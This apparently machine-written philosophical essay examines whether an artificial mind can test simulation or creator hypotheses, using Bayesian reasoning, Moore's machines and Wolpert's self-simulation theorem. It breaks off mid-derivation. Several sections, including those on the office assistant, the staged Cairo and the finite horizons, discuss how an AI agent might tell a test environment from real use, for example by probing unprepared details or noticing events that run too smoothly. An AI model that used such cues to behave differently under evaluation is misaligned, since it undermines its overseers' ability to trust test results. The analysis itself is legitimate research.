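# Testing creator and simulation hypotheses from inside an artificial mind

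## The hypotheses, their rivals and the evidence an artificial mind has

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that a computation, run from outside the world, produces the world that a mind observes. Its precursors include Zhuangzi's dream of being a butterfly, Descartes' evil demon and, more recently, the brain in a vat, which a scientist feeds false signals. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the hypothesis is true of humans, who have never met whoever made them, if anyone did, and who know of no simulation containing a human mind. An artificial mind here means a made system that takes in observations, acts and forms beliefs, whether or not it is conscious. Unlike humans, such a mind is known to have a maker, and the people who build these systems today routinely test them in imitation environments.

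An artificial mind may wonder whether its present surroundings are an imitation, whether the entire universe, including laboratories, is a simulation, and who is responsible for its own existence. These questions are easy to confuse, and some are much easier to test than others.

### Simulations, creators and their rivals

*Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from the philosopher David Chalmers' 2022 book *Reality+*, says that a mind is in a simulation if its inputs come from the simulation and its outputs affect it. His earlier essay *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) separates several ideas that are usually grouped together. The Creation Hypothesis is that beings outside physical space-time created space-time and its contents. The Computational Hypothesis is that computational processes underlie the smallest physical processes. Either could be true without the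 other, since a god might create a world that isn't computational at its most basic level, and a universe made of bits might have no creator. Chalmers argues that being in a simulation amounts to both hypotheses being true, plus the mind being outside physical space-time and the creators having intended to simulate a world. Discovering that physics is computational would therefore support only one component of the simulation hypothesis.

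A creator hypothesis is a claim about who or what made a mind or its world, and with what aims and powers. If the claim is about a world, its rivals are that nothing made the world or that some other maker did. An artificial mind has a maker by definition, so the rivals are different makers or the same maker with different aims. For example, a company may want useful work from a program, or it may want to see how the program behaves under pressure. The rival to a simulation hypothesis is that the world the mind observes is unsimulated. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) defines a simulation in a way that does not require a maker, but it lists many possible makers of whole worlds: human descendants replaying their own past, alien civilisations estimating how common other civilisations are, and makers who want to resurrect the dead or study the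 origin of advanced AI.

A global simulation is a simulation of the mind's entire universe, including its physics. A local simulation is a staged environment, such as a test, inside a larger world that the mind may know about. The rival hypothesis is that the mind is in the real setting that the stage imitates. Chalmers uses "local" more broadly, for any simulation that models only part of a universe in detail, such as New York or the Milky Way. He points out that such simulations run into problems at their edges. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, a man drives out of a simulated Southern California, passes signs saying the road is closed, and sees the mountains turn into thin green lines.

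Memory is another reason that small simulations of a human life tend to grow into large ones. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a simulation that contains only one city. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a New Yorker may come home with detailed memories of San Francisco, which something must have generated, and the obvious way to generate them is to simulate San Francisco. Chalmers allows an exception for "tiny" simulations, such as one of a person who is just waking and has not yet begun to think about the past. Some artificial minds are in roughly that state at the start of every session. They have general knowledge from training but may have no personal past for a simulator to fake, so this objection to small simulations is much weaker for them.

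A mind in a local simulation may also be right about nearly everything. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an AI agent that has an accurate picture of the world, and knows that people run simulations of agents like it, but does not know whether it is one of the simulated agents. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which is doubt about one's own place in a world rather than about what the world is like. The paper contrasts this with the human case, in which people who learned that they were in a simulation would have to change their whole view of the world and would still have to ask who was running it and what lay outside.

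A mind that is itself part of a simulation also differs from an unsimulated mind that receives simulated inputs. Chalmers calls the first a pure sim. His example of the second is Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, whose biological brain lies in a pod outside the simulation that feeds it. The difference matters for humans because someone convinced that a simulated brain could never be conscious can rule out being a pure sim, but not being in Neo's position. A program under test is usually in Neo's position, because it runs on a real computer and only the messages it receives are fake. It would be a pure sim if that computer were itself part of a simulated world, as in a global simulation. The program is unlikely to notice the difference by looking inward. Kovarik and colleagues observe that an agent perceives its environment only through a stream of bits, which could in principle be identical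 in both cases, and that the agent's own computation runs in much the same way inside a simulation or outside one.

### The office assistant

One example illustrates most of these distinctions. A program works as an office assistant. It reads messages, consults calendars, answers questions and books meetings. On the real-office hypothesis, the messages come from people who work in the office. On the script hypothesis, a script imitating such people generates the messages, and there is no office. The program and its training are the same in both cases. The script is a local simulation, so the script hypothesis leaves open whether the universe containing the script is also simulated.

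In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built an imitation of a company's workspace on Slack, a messaging service, in which four invented employees hand the staffing of a project to their AI agents. Each agent can read its employee's messages and calendar. The researchers planted private messages so that some agents could not be honest, keep a confidence and get their employee the desired assignment all at once. They wanted to see which of the three the agents would give up. Three of the employees just asked their agents to handle the staffing, and every agent had a standing instruction not to reveal what its employee had shared in private. An agent could have guessed correctly that the workspace was an imitation without knowing what it was for, which is a question for a creator hypothesis.

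*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a real setting and a simulated copy of it. In the real setting, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, managed two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to spend on building desk lamps. The researchers then used the records to build a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another instance of the model plays the workers, the shops and the city. An agent in the simulation gets the original task text and budget, and the simulated workers send it photographs based on those the real workers took.

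### What an artificial mind has to go on

The office assistant's most obvious evidence is its input stream, the messages and calendar entries that reach it, but it also has the results of its own actions. Its history at a given moment is the finite sequence of observations it has received and actions it has taken. Actions matter because they can lead to parts of a simulation that its builders did not prepare. The facts behind the simulated Cairo are based on 23 businesses that the workers or the managing model had really dealt with. For much of the rest, Ahmed and Khalil drew values from plausible ranges. In trials where the agent had no hint about where to shop, about a third of the log entries that named any business included at least one outside the 23. Similarly, if an assistant asks a colleague about last year's office party, the script's reply may be invented rather than based on recorded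 fact, and the assistant may have no way of noticing.

Memory and training are another source of evidence. Training gives the assistant a sense of how offices usually run and how tests usually look, and it needs both to read its messages as evidence. But it cannot tell the two offices apart by training alone, because it brings the same training to both. Memory of earlier sessions, if it has any, lets it compare one day with another.

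The last source is whatever access the mind has to its own states. Philosophers call this access privileged when a mind knows its states differently from how others know them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people know they feel without watching their own behaviour. It is unclear whether language models have anything similar, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model's internal processing and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Two Claude models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the insertion was at the best place and strength. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with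 their internal states from manipulation of their input. They suspect that the successes come from a general sense that something is odd.

With better introspection, the assistant could learn what it was thinking about, or perhaps that somebody had interfered with its thinking. It still could not tell whether a person or a script sent the messages, because identical messages produce identical internal states in either case.

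Humans also rely on perception, action, memory and introspection, all of which can mislead them, but other people have more control over an artificial mind's evidence. Its operators can run many copies of it, perhaps one in a real office and a hundred in scripted ones, and give every copy the same experiences on its first morning. They can reset it, erasing suspicions it has built up over a week. They can also edit its internal states, including its record of what it intended. In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model denied intending an out-of-place word that the experimenter had put into its answer. When the experimenter also inserted the word's pattern into the model's earlier processing, the model accepted the word as intended.

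Finally, its makers can tell it about themselves and its situation. People don't generally agree that any creator has done this for humans. This is potentially the best evidence an artificial mind has about its origins, but its reliability depends on the makers' honesty and competence. In 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described models that mistook real computer systems for staged ones after their instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation.

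### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine such evidence with what a mind believed beforehand. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the rival. For evidence E, the rule reads:

P(script | E) / P(real | E) = [P(script) / P(real)] × [P(E | script) / P(E | real)]

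Suppose the assistant knows that its operators run one scripted day for every four real ones. Its prior is then 0.2 for the script and 0.8 for the real office, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a day passes in which nobody replies late, misreads an answer or changes a plan. If 30% of scripted days are this smooth and only 5% of real ones are, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which gives the script a posterior of 0.6. A second smooth day would raise it to 0.9, provided that one smooth day does not make the next more likely on either hypothesis. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as a greeting that is equally common in both offices, would not change the posterior.

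The figures are invented, but the clue is realistic. Ahmed and Khalil found that a language model left to simulate a city makes life too easy. In an early version, an agent reached its target by taping light strips inside cardboard tubes, an untested design that worked every time. The researchers then made setbacks as frequent as they had been in Cairo. The simulated workers' mistakes were also too mild, amounting to late reports and detours of a few minutes, so the researchers had a separate program draw more serious ones at random, in the proportions they had seen among the real workers. Each such fix pushes a likelihood ratio towards 1, and an agent that relied on smoothness as a sign of staging would lose its clue.

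The 30% in the calculation also depends on an auxiliary assumption, a further premise about how the script works or what its author wanted. "A script sends these messages" does not by itself imply any particular number of smooth days. An author interested in the assistant's patience might fill every day with late replies, in which case a smooth day would be evidence for the real office. The prior needs a basis too, which here was a known ratio of scripted to real days. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for universes, though Nick Bostrom tries to reason about what it would be in his simulation argument.

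### Three senses of "testable"

People who disagree about whether the simulation hypothesis is testable often mean different things by "testable". In the strictest sense, a hypothesis is testable if some possible observation would refute it, meaning that the hypothesis gives that observation zero probability. A 501st distinct message would refute the claim that the assistant's messages come from a fixed stock of 500, but no message could refute the claim that some script sends them, since a script could in principle send anything. Chalmers makes the same point about the whole world in the Nautilus excerpt, where he argues that any supposed proof that we are outside a simulation could itself be simulated.

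A weaker sense requires only that some possible observation would change the hypothesis's probability, meaning that the likelihood ratio against a stated rival would differ from 1. Chalmers thinks there could be very strong evidence for a simulation in this sense. Simulators might turn the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in mid-air, or show people the source code. He adds that even this would not be proof, because the world might be unsimulated and full of wizards who like to deceive people. If seeing the bridge upside down would raise the probability of a simulation, then each day it stays put must lower that probability, though perhaps by too little to matter.

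This weaker sense depends heavily on which auxiliary assumptions one allows. The philosopher Elliott Sober has proposed a criterion of testability that also compares a hypothesis with a rival, and Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that its restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are far too weak. This worry is serious for creator hypotheses, because anyone free to assume that the creator wanted whatever was observed can get a favourable likelihood ratio from any observation.

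A hypothesis is testable in practice if a mind can make an observation that would shift the hypothesis's probability, using the time, memory and tools it has, so testability can differ from one mind to another. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each submit a program to a trusted third party. The program takes in a list of numbers and returns the sum to donate, and the third party runs it many times in simulation and once for real. They are confident that, barring flaws in the set-up, no program could tell which run was real. If the programs instead had to send the money through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems, and a program would have many more places to look for mistakes. The office assistant is somewhere between these cases, and its chances of telling whether it is in a simulation improve with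 every calendar, shared folder and outside telephone number it can check.

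## Observational equivalence

Checking a calendar or a telephone number can expose a script only if the script might respond differently from a real office. If every response is equally probable from either one, more checking won't help. Two hypotheses related in this way are observationally equivalent. Many arguments that the simulation hypothesis can't be tested rely on this equivalence, so it matters exactly what equivalence requires and which simulations meet that requirement.

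### Definition and proof

An environment, in the technical sense, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next observation, based on the history so far and the action the mind has just taken. For an environment μ, this probability is μ(o | h, a), where o is the observation, h the history and a the action. A policy π is a way of acting, and gives each action a probability π(a | h). Together, the two determine the probability of any history:

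P(a₁o₁a₂o₂… | μ, π) = π(a₁) × μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁, a₂) × …

Two environments μ and ν are observationally equivalent if P(h | μ, π) = P(h | ν, π) for every finite history h and every policy π. The proof that no evidence can favour either of them takes two lines:

1. Whatever history h the mind has had, the likelihood ratio P(h | μ, π) / P(h | ν, π) is 1, by definition.
2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by 1, and since h could be any history, the same is true at every later moment.

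The mind's own choices cannot help it distinguish between the two hypotheses. It chooses based only on its history, so the π terms are the same under both hypotheses and cancel out. Anything it learns by introspection also counts as an observation.

The definition compares probabilities rather than outcomes. Two fair coins are equivalent even if one lands heads and the other tails. Similarly, a script is equivalent to a real office if every message is equally likely to come from either, even if the script sends different messages from the ones the office would have sent that day.

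### Moore's machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about the inside of a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state has a fixed output, and the current state and the input determine the next state.

Suppose a lamp has a button, and at each step an observer either presses it or waits. Lamp A has two states, dark and lit. A press switches it from one to the other, and waiting changes nothing. Lamp B has four states because it counts presses from 0 to 3 and then starts again at 0. It is dark when the count is 0 or 2 and lit when the count is 1 or 3. The two lamps differ inside, but if they start with the same brightness, no sequence of presses and waits will make them look different. This is because each state of B matches the state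 of A with the same brightness, and every input takes matching states to matching states.

Lamp C works like lamp B, except that if the observer waits while the count is 3, the count drops to 0 and the lamp goes dark.

| | Start | Press | Press | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | dark | lit | dark | lit | lit |
| Lamp B | dark | lit | dark | lit | lit |
| Lamp C | dark | lit | dark | lit | dark |

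No sequence of three inputs distinguishes lamp C from the others, and this is the only sequence of four that does. Someone who only presses the button, or only waits, will never detect the difference.

Two environments are passively equivalent if they agree on every history that can arise under one particular way of acting. They are actively equivalent if they agree under every way of acting, which is what the definition above requires. Lamps A and C are passively equivalent for an observer who only presses. Lamps A and B are actively equivalent.

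The difference matters for staged environments because passive equivalence is much easier to produce. An assistant that only reads messages could not distinguish a live office from a recording of one. If it asked a question, it could tell, because the recorded colleagues would carry on as if it had said nothing. Chalmers draws a related distinction in the Nautilus excerpt between pre-programmed simulations, which follow a single course of events, and open-ended ones, in which events depend partly on what the inhabitants choose. A pre-programmed world could convince pure sims, whose choices the builders could include in the program, but it is a poor way to fool an assistant whose decisions the builders don't control.

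A simulation can match a world's behaviour without matching its mechanism. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) distinguishes strong simulation, in which the states of one machine correspond step by step to states of the other, from behavioural simulation, in which only the outputs have to agree. It describes two ten-state machines that simulate each other behaviourally, although neither strongly simulates the other. Similarly, a script could produce the right messages for an office without containing anything that corresponds to a colleague's tiredness or a broken printer.

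Calude and colleagues also prove that every machine has a smallest behavioural equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Merging all the states that no sequence of inputs could distinguish produces this machine. Lamp B reduces to lamp A, while lamp C is already as small as possible. The smallest machine contains everything about the original that could affect an output, so an experimenter who sees only outputs cannot learn more. The experimenter may not learn even that much, because Moore proved that any finite experiment leaves other machines that would have given the same results.

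### Observers inside and outside a system

Someone could open lamp B and count its states, but an inhabitant of a simulated world has no way to open that world. *Time generated by intrinsic observers* (Svozil, 1996) calls an observer intrinsic if it is an inseparable part of the system it observes. An extrinsic observer has a "God's eye" view and can watch the system without changing it. Svozil credits an early version of the idea to the 18th-century physicist Boskovich, who argued that if everything shrank in proportion, including the observers, they would have exactly the same impressions as before.

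Svozil's *Computational universes* gives a more detailed example. Its universe is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update at every step according to their own contents and those of their neighbours. Signals travel at one cell per step. Two clocks drift along the row together at a third of that speed, and the inhabitants travelling with them want to synchronise them. They use Einstein's convention, which requires a signal to take as long on the way out as on the way back. A signal leaves the first clock when that clock reads 1, reaches the second when it reads 4, and returns when the first reads 5. The outward trip therefore seems to take three units and the return trip one. The inhabitants move the first clock forward by one unit, so the readings become 2, 4 and 6, and they now regard the clocks as synchronised.

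An extrinsic observer, who can see the row of cells, would disagree, because this observer sees that the clocks are moving and that the signal had to catch up with the second one. The inhabitants' definition of simultaneity leaves this fact out of their description of the world. They may eventually discover it, though, because Svozil notes that in discrete models such results are only approximate, and hold down to the scale at which individual cells start to matter.

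Intrinsic observers also get only one copy of their world. Svozil illustrates this limitation with a three-state machine. An observer can ask whether it is in state 1, 2 or 3. The machine outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no, then moves to the state the observer asked about. Suppose it starts in state 2 and the observer asks about state 1. The output is 0, which leaves states 2 and 3 as possibilities, but the machine is now in state 1, so the observer can never find out which of the two it started in. With several identical copies, the observer could have asked each a different question.

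States 2 and 3 are not equivalent, because asking about state 2 would have distinguished them. A particular mind can therefore be unable to choose between two hypotheses that are not equivalent, because an earlier test destroyed the evidence that a later one needed. The office assistant has this problem whenever a question it asks changes how its colleagues, or the script, behave afterwards. Its operators are better placed because they can start a fresh copy for every question they have about it.

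### The stream of bits

In their bit-stream argument, Kovarik and colleagues apply the idea of an embedded observer to AI agents. An agent perceives its environment only as a stream of bits, so it could not infer that it was in a simulation if the simulator supplied the right bits.

One objection the paper considers is that indistinguishable simulations are impossible in principle, perhaps because simulated consciousness is not real consciousness and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. Kovarik and colleagues reply that a computer runs an AI agent in much the same way in a simulation as in real use, and that even if conscious, human-level AI could always detect a simulation, simpler agents could still be fooled. Such agents already go through tests that they cannot distinguish from real use. Kovarik and colleagues think the right question is which agents a simulator can fool, and whether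 an agent can be advanced enough to do a given task but simple enough to be fooled by a simulation of it.

The other objection is that such simulations are impossible in practice, since a capable agent might pick an experiment at random and find a flaw. The authors rightly take this more seriously, because the bit-stream argument shows that an equivalent environment exists mathematically, as a rule that turns histories into probabilities for the next bits, but not that anyone can build one. As lamp C illustrates, reproducing the stream produced by one series of actions is not enough. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible series of twenty actions. The simulator only has to respond to the one the agent takes, but which one that will be isn't known in advance.

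Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with how much the agent interacts with the real world. They also expect it to depend on how actively the agent tries to work out where it is.

### Wolpert's self-simulation

The bit-stream argument concerns local simulations, in which the agent and the simulator share a larger world. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers simulations of whole universes or parts of them. He proves that a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates the universe, including the computer itself.

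In Wolpert's framework, a universe consists of a computer and an environment, which is everything else. Time passes in steps, and each state determines the next. The environment has a finite number of states, but the computer's memory can grow without limit. The proof also needs two assumptions. The first, a form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, is that a computer program could compute the universe's state at any future time from its initial state. The second is the reverse thesis, that the universe can run any computer program if it starts in the right state. For self-simulation, Wolpert uses a version of the reverse thesis in which the computer initially holds only the program and gets its data from the environment.

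On Wolpert's definition, one universe simulates another if its computer can compute the other universe's state after any length of time, from any initial state. It follows that a universe satisfying the reverse thesis can simulate any universe satisfying the first thesis. Self-simulation looks much harder, because the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end.

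Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time t if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. Self-simulation requires a program n* such that, for every w,

output of n* on input w = g(t, w, n*)

The difficulty is that n* appears on both sides, because the program has to work out the future of a universe that contains the program itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, solves this. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, some program gives the same results as the procedure would give if it received that program's own text. A familiar special case is a program that prints its own source code. Since g is computable by assumption, n* exists. There is also a method for constructing it, and n* always finishes in a finite time.

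Wolpert proves that a computer simulating the universe that contains it cannot finish computing the universe's state at time t until after t. If it finished by t, its memory at t would hold a complete description of the universe at that moment, including both the environment and the memory itself, so the description would have to be longer than itself.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how the delay avoids an endless regress. The computer records the environment's initial state and then only counts until time t. Its own state at that moment is easy to record, because only the counter has changed. Afterwards it calculates the environment's state at time t and adds that to its record. Wolpert concedes that this may look like a mild form of cheating, and describes another version in which the computer keeps calculating throughout and is always somewhat behind events.

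Now suppose people in the environment are running such a computer. The simulated people start in the same state as the people outside, and the same function g determines everything that happens to them. If those outside perform an experiment, those inside perform it too and get the same result, even if its purpose was to discover which of the two groups they belong to. The observed history has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Running the program in encrypted form would make no difference to the people inside.

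Wolpert goes further and says it is meaningless to ask which of the two is really us. This claim depends on both the mathematics and the further assumption that two hypotheses mean the same thing if they predict the same observations.

Wolpert establishes only a logical possibility and does not assume that our universe satisfies either thesis. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), Chalmers doubts that a finite universe could simulate a copy of itself, and suggests thinking instead of complex universes that simulate simpler ones. Wolpert's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it relies on a computer with unlimited room to grow. The main definition also requires only that the computer produce the right state for one moment. The claim that the calculation contains people who live through the moments before is a further assumption. Wolpert says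 that the results also hold for simulations that output a whole series of states, which makes the assumption easier to accept but doesn't prove it.

### Perfect and imperfect simulations

Chalmers distinguishes perfect simulations, which follow all the laws of physics, from imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. In the Nautilus interview he says we might be able to test for an imperfect simulation, for example by finding that the laws of physics hold only approximately. A perfect simulation, he says, is almost by definition indistinguishable from the reality it simulates.

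The "almost" is needed because faithful physics and identical observations are not quite the same. A simulation could follow the laws exactly until the simulators interrupt it to send a message, and its inhabitants would then see something they would not have seen in the unsimulated world. A simulation could also approximate the physics in ways its inhabitants could never detect. Evidence depends on observations, so in this report a perfect simulation is one whose inhabitants would have exactly the observations they would have in the unsimulated world, which makes the two observationally equivalent.

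Peter Godfrey-Smith has questioned whether a perfect simulation of a brain is possible, and asks how precisely it would have to reproduce the timing of events. Chalmers replies that the simulation hypothesis requires only humanlike simulated beings, not perfect simulations. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, so a simulation has to be precise only down to the level of the noise, though it might also have to reproduce the noise's statistical pattern.

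This reply makes the simulation hypothesis more plausible but also easier to test, because a simulation that is merely humanlike may differ from an unsimulated world in ways that a careful enough experiment would reveal. Chalmers can consistently hold that humanlike simulations are a serious possibility and that nobody can rule out a perfect one, but it doesn't follow that the most likely simulations are undetectable.

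### From undetectable to untestable

The simulation hypothesis covers both perfect and imperfect simulations, and its probability depends on how well each kind fits the evidence. So although nobody could detect a perfect simulation, it does not follow that nobody could test the hypothesis.

Suppose a mind believes that if it is in a simulation, the simulation is equally likely to be perfect or glitchy. It has a test that produces an anomaly 10% of the time in a glitchy simulation and 0.1% of the time in an unsimulated world, where the cause is faulty equipment. A perfect simulation reproduces the faulty equipment, so its anomaly rate is also 0.1%. The probability of an anomaly on the simulation hypothesis is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of simulation. A normal result gives a ratio of about 0.95, which is slight evidence against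 simulation. If runs of the test are independent within each kind of world, fifty normal results in a row bring the combined ratio down to about 0.5.

In this example, half of the mind's initial belief in a simulation went to perfect simulations, which no test can detect. Any number of normal results can therefore only halve the odds of a simulation, while a single anomaly can be strong evidence for one. Normal results could lower the odds further if the mind had given less of its belief to perfect simulations at the start. Wolpert similarly says that experiments that look for bugs in the simulating program, or for signs that it runs on a digital computer, can give only partial answers.

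Observations can change the probability of a simulation even when every simulation is perfect. Suppose that half of the assistant's working days are set in a large company and half in a small one. Its operators use a perfect script for 40% of the large-company days and 2% of the small-company days. Before reading anything, the assistant should assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21 to the day being scripted. If it then sees the large company's letterhead, the probability rises to 0.4. The letterhead rules out the small company, where scripts are rare, even though it does not distinguish a real large company from a perfect script of one.

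Evidence cannot distinguish a perfect simulation from the unsimulated version of the same world, but it can still distinguish that simulation from a different world. The assistant needed to know how often its operators use scripts, but nobody has comparable figures for a global simulation, so the argument depends on whatever prior probabilities one can justify.

The inference from undetectable to untestable therefore works only when the hypotheses being compared are a perfect simulation of a given world and that same world unsimulated. Staged environments for artificial minds rarely fit this case. The simple programs that return a sum to donate may be in a perfect local simulation, since they receive only a list of numbers. The managing agent in the simulated Cairo was not in one, because language models had to improvise much of the city.

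### The objection from better instruments

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenged claims of equivalence more generally in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They pointed out that what scientists can observe changes as their instruments improve, and that theories usually make predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, which scientists add and discard over time. Two theories that agree about everything observable now may disagree once there is a new instrument or assumption. Laudan and Leplin concluded that any judgement of equivalence is provisional and depends on the state of knowledge at the time.

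Newton's mechanics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. If physicists had later discovered an effect that depends on absolute velocity, the two hypotheses would have stopped being equivalent, although neither had changed.

Two hypotheses can be equivalent relative to the instruments an observer has now and become distinguishable when those instruments improve. This is a good objection to most claims that a real simulation is undetectable. An assistant that can only read messages may be unable to find any fault in a script, but it might find one after its operators give it a web browser. In a larger example from the Nautilus excerpt, simulators who have only sketched the far side of the moon will need to revise it once their inhabitants' spacecraft can photograph it. Until then, the inhabitants' instruments cannot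 distinguish the sketch from a detailed moon.

The objection does not work against perfect simulations, because their equivalence does not depend on present instruments. The definition covers every possible history of actions and observations under every way of acting, including histories in which someone builds a new telescope and looks through it. New auxiliary assumptions do not help either, because a new law of physics would change the expected observations in the unsimulated world and in a perfect simulation of it in exactly the same way.

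Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favour one of two equivalent theories indirectly, by supporting a broader theory that implies only one of them. Such evidence cannot favour either a perfect simulation or its unsimulated counterpart, because it would have to reach the mind as part of its history, and that history is equally probable under both hypotheses.

The reply succeeds because equivalence is part of the definition of a "perfect simulation", but it gives no reason to believe that any particular simulation is perfect. An engineer who says that a test environment is indistinguishable from the real thing is making an empirical claim about that environment and the minds in it, and Laudan and Leplin's objection fully applies to that claim.

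## Finite horizons

Lamp C differs from lamp A, but an observer who stops after three inputs may never find out. Staged environments are usually like lamp C. Some series of actions would make them behave differently from the real setting, but the mind inside may not get that far. Its horizon is the number of steps over which it can gather and retain evidence. A mind with a short horizon can be as ignorant as if the two settings were observationally equivalent, although more time or memory might help it tell them apart.

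### Moore's theorem on finite experiments

According to Moore's theorem, any finite experiment leaves open some machines that a further experiment would rule out. Suppose an observer spends 1,000 steps pressing lamp A's button or waiting. A rival lamp could contain a copy of lamp A and a counter. It behaves exactly like lamp A for 1,000 steps, and from then on it is lit whenever lamp A would be dark, and vice versa. One more step would expose this rival, but not a similar one whose counter runs to 1,001. Experimenting on many identical copies of the lamp doesn't help, because the counter only has to outlast the longest run.

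The rival needs about 2,000 internal states because it has to keep count, so an observer who knew that the lamp had at most four states could rule out the rival. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if a machine has r states, no two of them equivalent, an experiment of r − 1 steps is enough to distinguish any two of them, and no smaller number is enough for every machine. The bound also covers two separate machines, because one can treat them as one machine with two possible starting states. Lamps A and C have six states between them, so any difference must show up within five steps, and it does so at the fourth.

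Two lamps with at most four states each have at most eight between them, so if they can behave differently at all, some sequence of seven steps will show it. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to press or wait over seven steps. An observer with 128 fresh copies of the lamp could try them all, and would then know how the lamp would behave for ever. Without a bound on the number of states, no procedure can identify every machine, though according to the encyclopedia a large share of machines are still identifiable.

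For an artificial mind, realistic bounds are enormous. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A mind that knew such a computer was producing its world would have the bound it needed, but the bound would be too large to use.

The encyclopedia gives a second, much smaller bound, which holds for almost all machines, on the number of steps needed to tell which of two states a machine started in. For a machine with 65,536 states, two inputs and two outputs, this bound is 8 steps, whereas the worst case takes 65,535. Differences that stay hidden for long are therefore rare among machines picked at random. This only partly reassures a mind whose surroundings somebody designed, because the designer may have deliberately included a difference that appears late.

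### Verifiable, refutable and decidable claims

Formal learning theory studies which questions an inquirer can answer correctly in the long run, given some assumptions about the possible answers. In *Formal Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, Kelly (2022) asks which theories an inquirer can reliably distinguish with a given kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines a claim as verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will rule out every alternative. A claim is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will rule it out. A claim is decidable if it is both.

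The entry illustrates the definitions with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another. "Some observed raven is not black" is verifiable, because if it is true, a non-black raven will eventually turn up. It is not refutable, because no number of black ravens shows that the next will also be black. "All observed ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, for the same reasons. Claims about a creator can be classified in the same way, assuming for now that interventions are unmistakable and that the mind observes forever and forgets nothing.

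| Claim | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| The creator will intervene some day | yes | no |
| The creator never intervenes | no | yes |
| The creator intervenes by step T | yes | yes |
| The creator intervenes infinitely often | no | no |

The claim about step T is decidable because the mind only has to wait until T. Putting a date on a prediction is therefore the simplest way to make it testable, provided the date falls within the mind's horizon.

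The assumption that interventions are unmistakable matters because verification depends on which alternatives we consider. If the alternatives include Chalmers' deceitful wizards, we cannot verify from an upside-down bridge that a creator has intervened.

Refutability in this sense also requires more than a conflict with some possible observation. For example, an intervention at the first step would contradict the claim that the creator will leave that step alone and intervene later. But if the creator never intervenes, the claim is false and no finite evidence will show it.

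A mind can do better than the table suggests by guessing. It could believe from the start that the creator never intervenes, and give up that belief at the first intervention. Whatever the creator does, this mind ends up with the true belief and keeps it. A mind that believes only what the evidence entails would never reach the truth in a world without interventions. But the mind that guesses may never know that it has found the truth, which is the point of William James's remark, quoted in the encyclopedia, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

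Guessing does not work for some questions, such as whether the creator's interventions will ever end. A creator who knew how the mind formed its beliefs could wait for the mind to conclude that the interventions were over, then intervene, and keep repeating this. If the mind always returns to that conclusion, the interventions never end and the mind is wrong infinitely often. If it eventually stops returning to it, the creator waits forever, so the interventions have ended but the mind never settles on that belief. This fits a general theorem in the encyclopedia, under which reliable guessing is possible only if each rival answer amounts to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". "Finitely many interventions" amounts to such a list, since it means none, or at most one, or at most two, and so on, but "infinitely many" does not.

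### What quiet steps are worth

A long run of quiet steps can't refute the claim that the creator will intervene some day, but it can make the claim less probable. Suppose that the creator, if there is one, intervenes with probability p at each step, independently of what happened before. Then

P(n quiet steps | p) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the rival hypothesis is that nobody ever intervenes, n steps without an intervention have a probability of 1 under it, so (1 − p)ⁿ is also the likelihood ratio. For p = 0.001, the ratio is about 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.007 after 5,000. A mind that began with even odds would give this kind of creator a probability of 27% at step 1,000 and less than 1% at step 5,000.

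The mind usually won't know p. If it regards all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it has to average over them:

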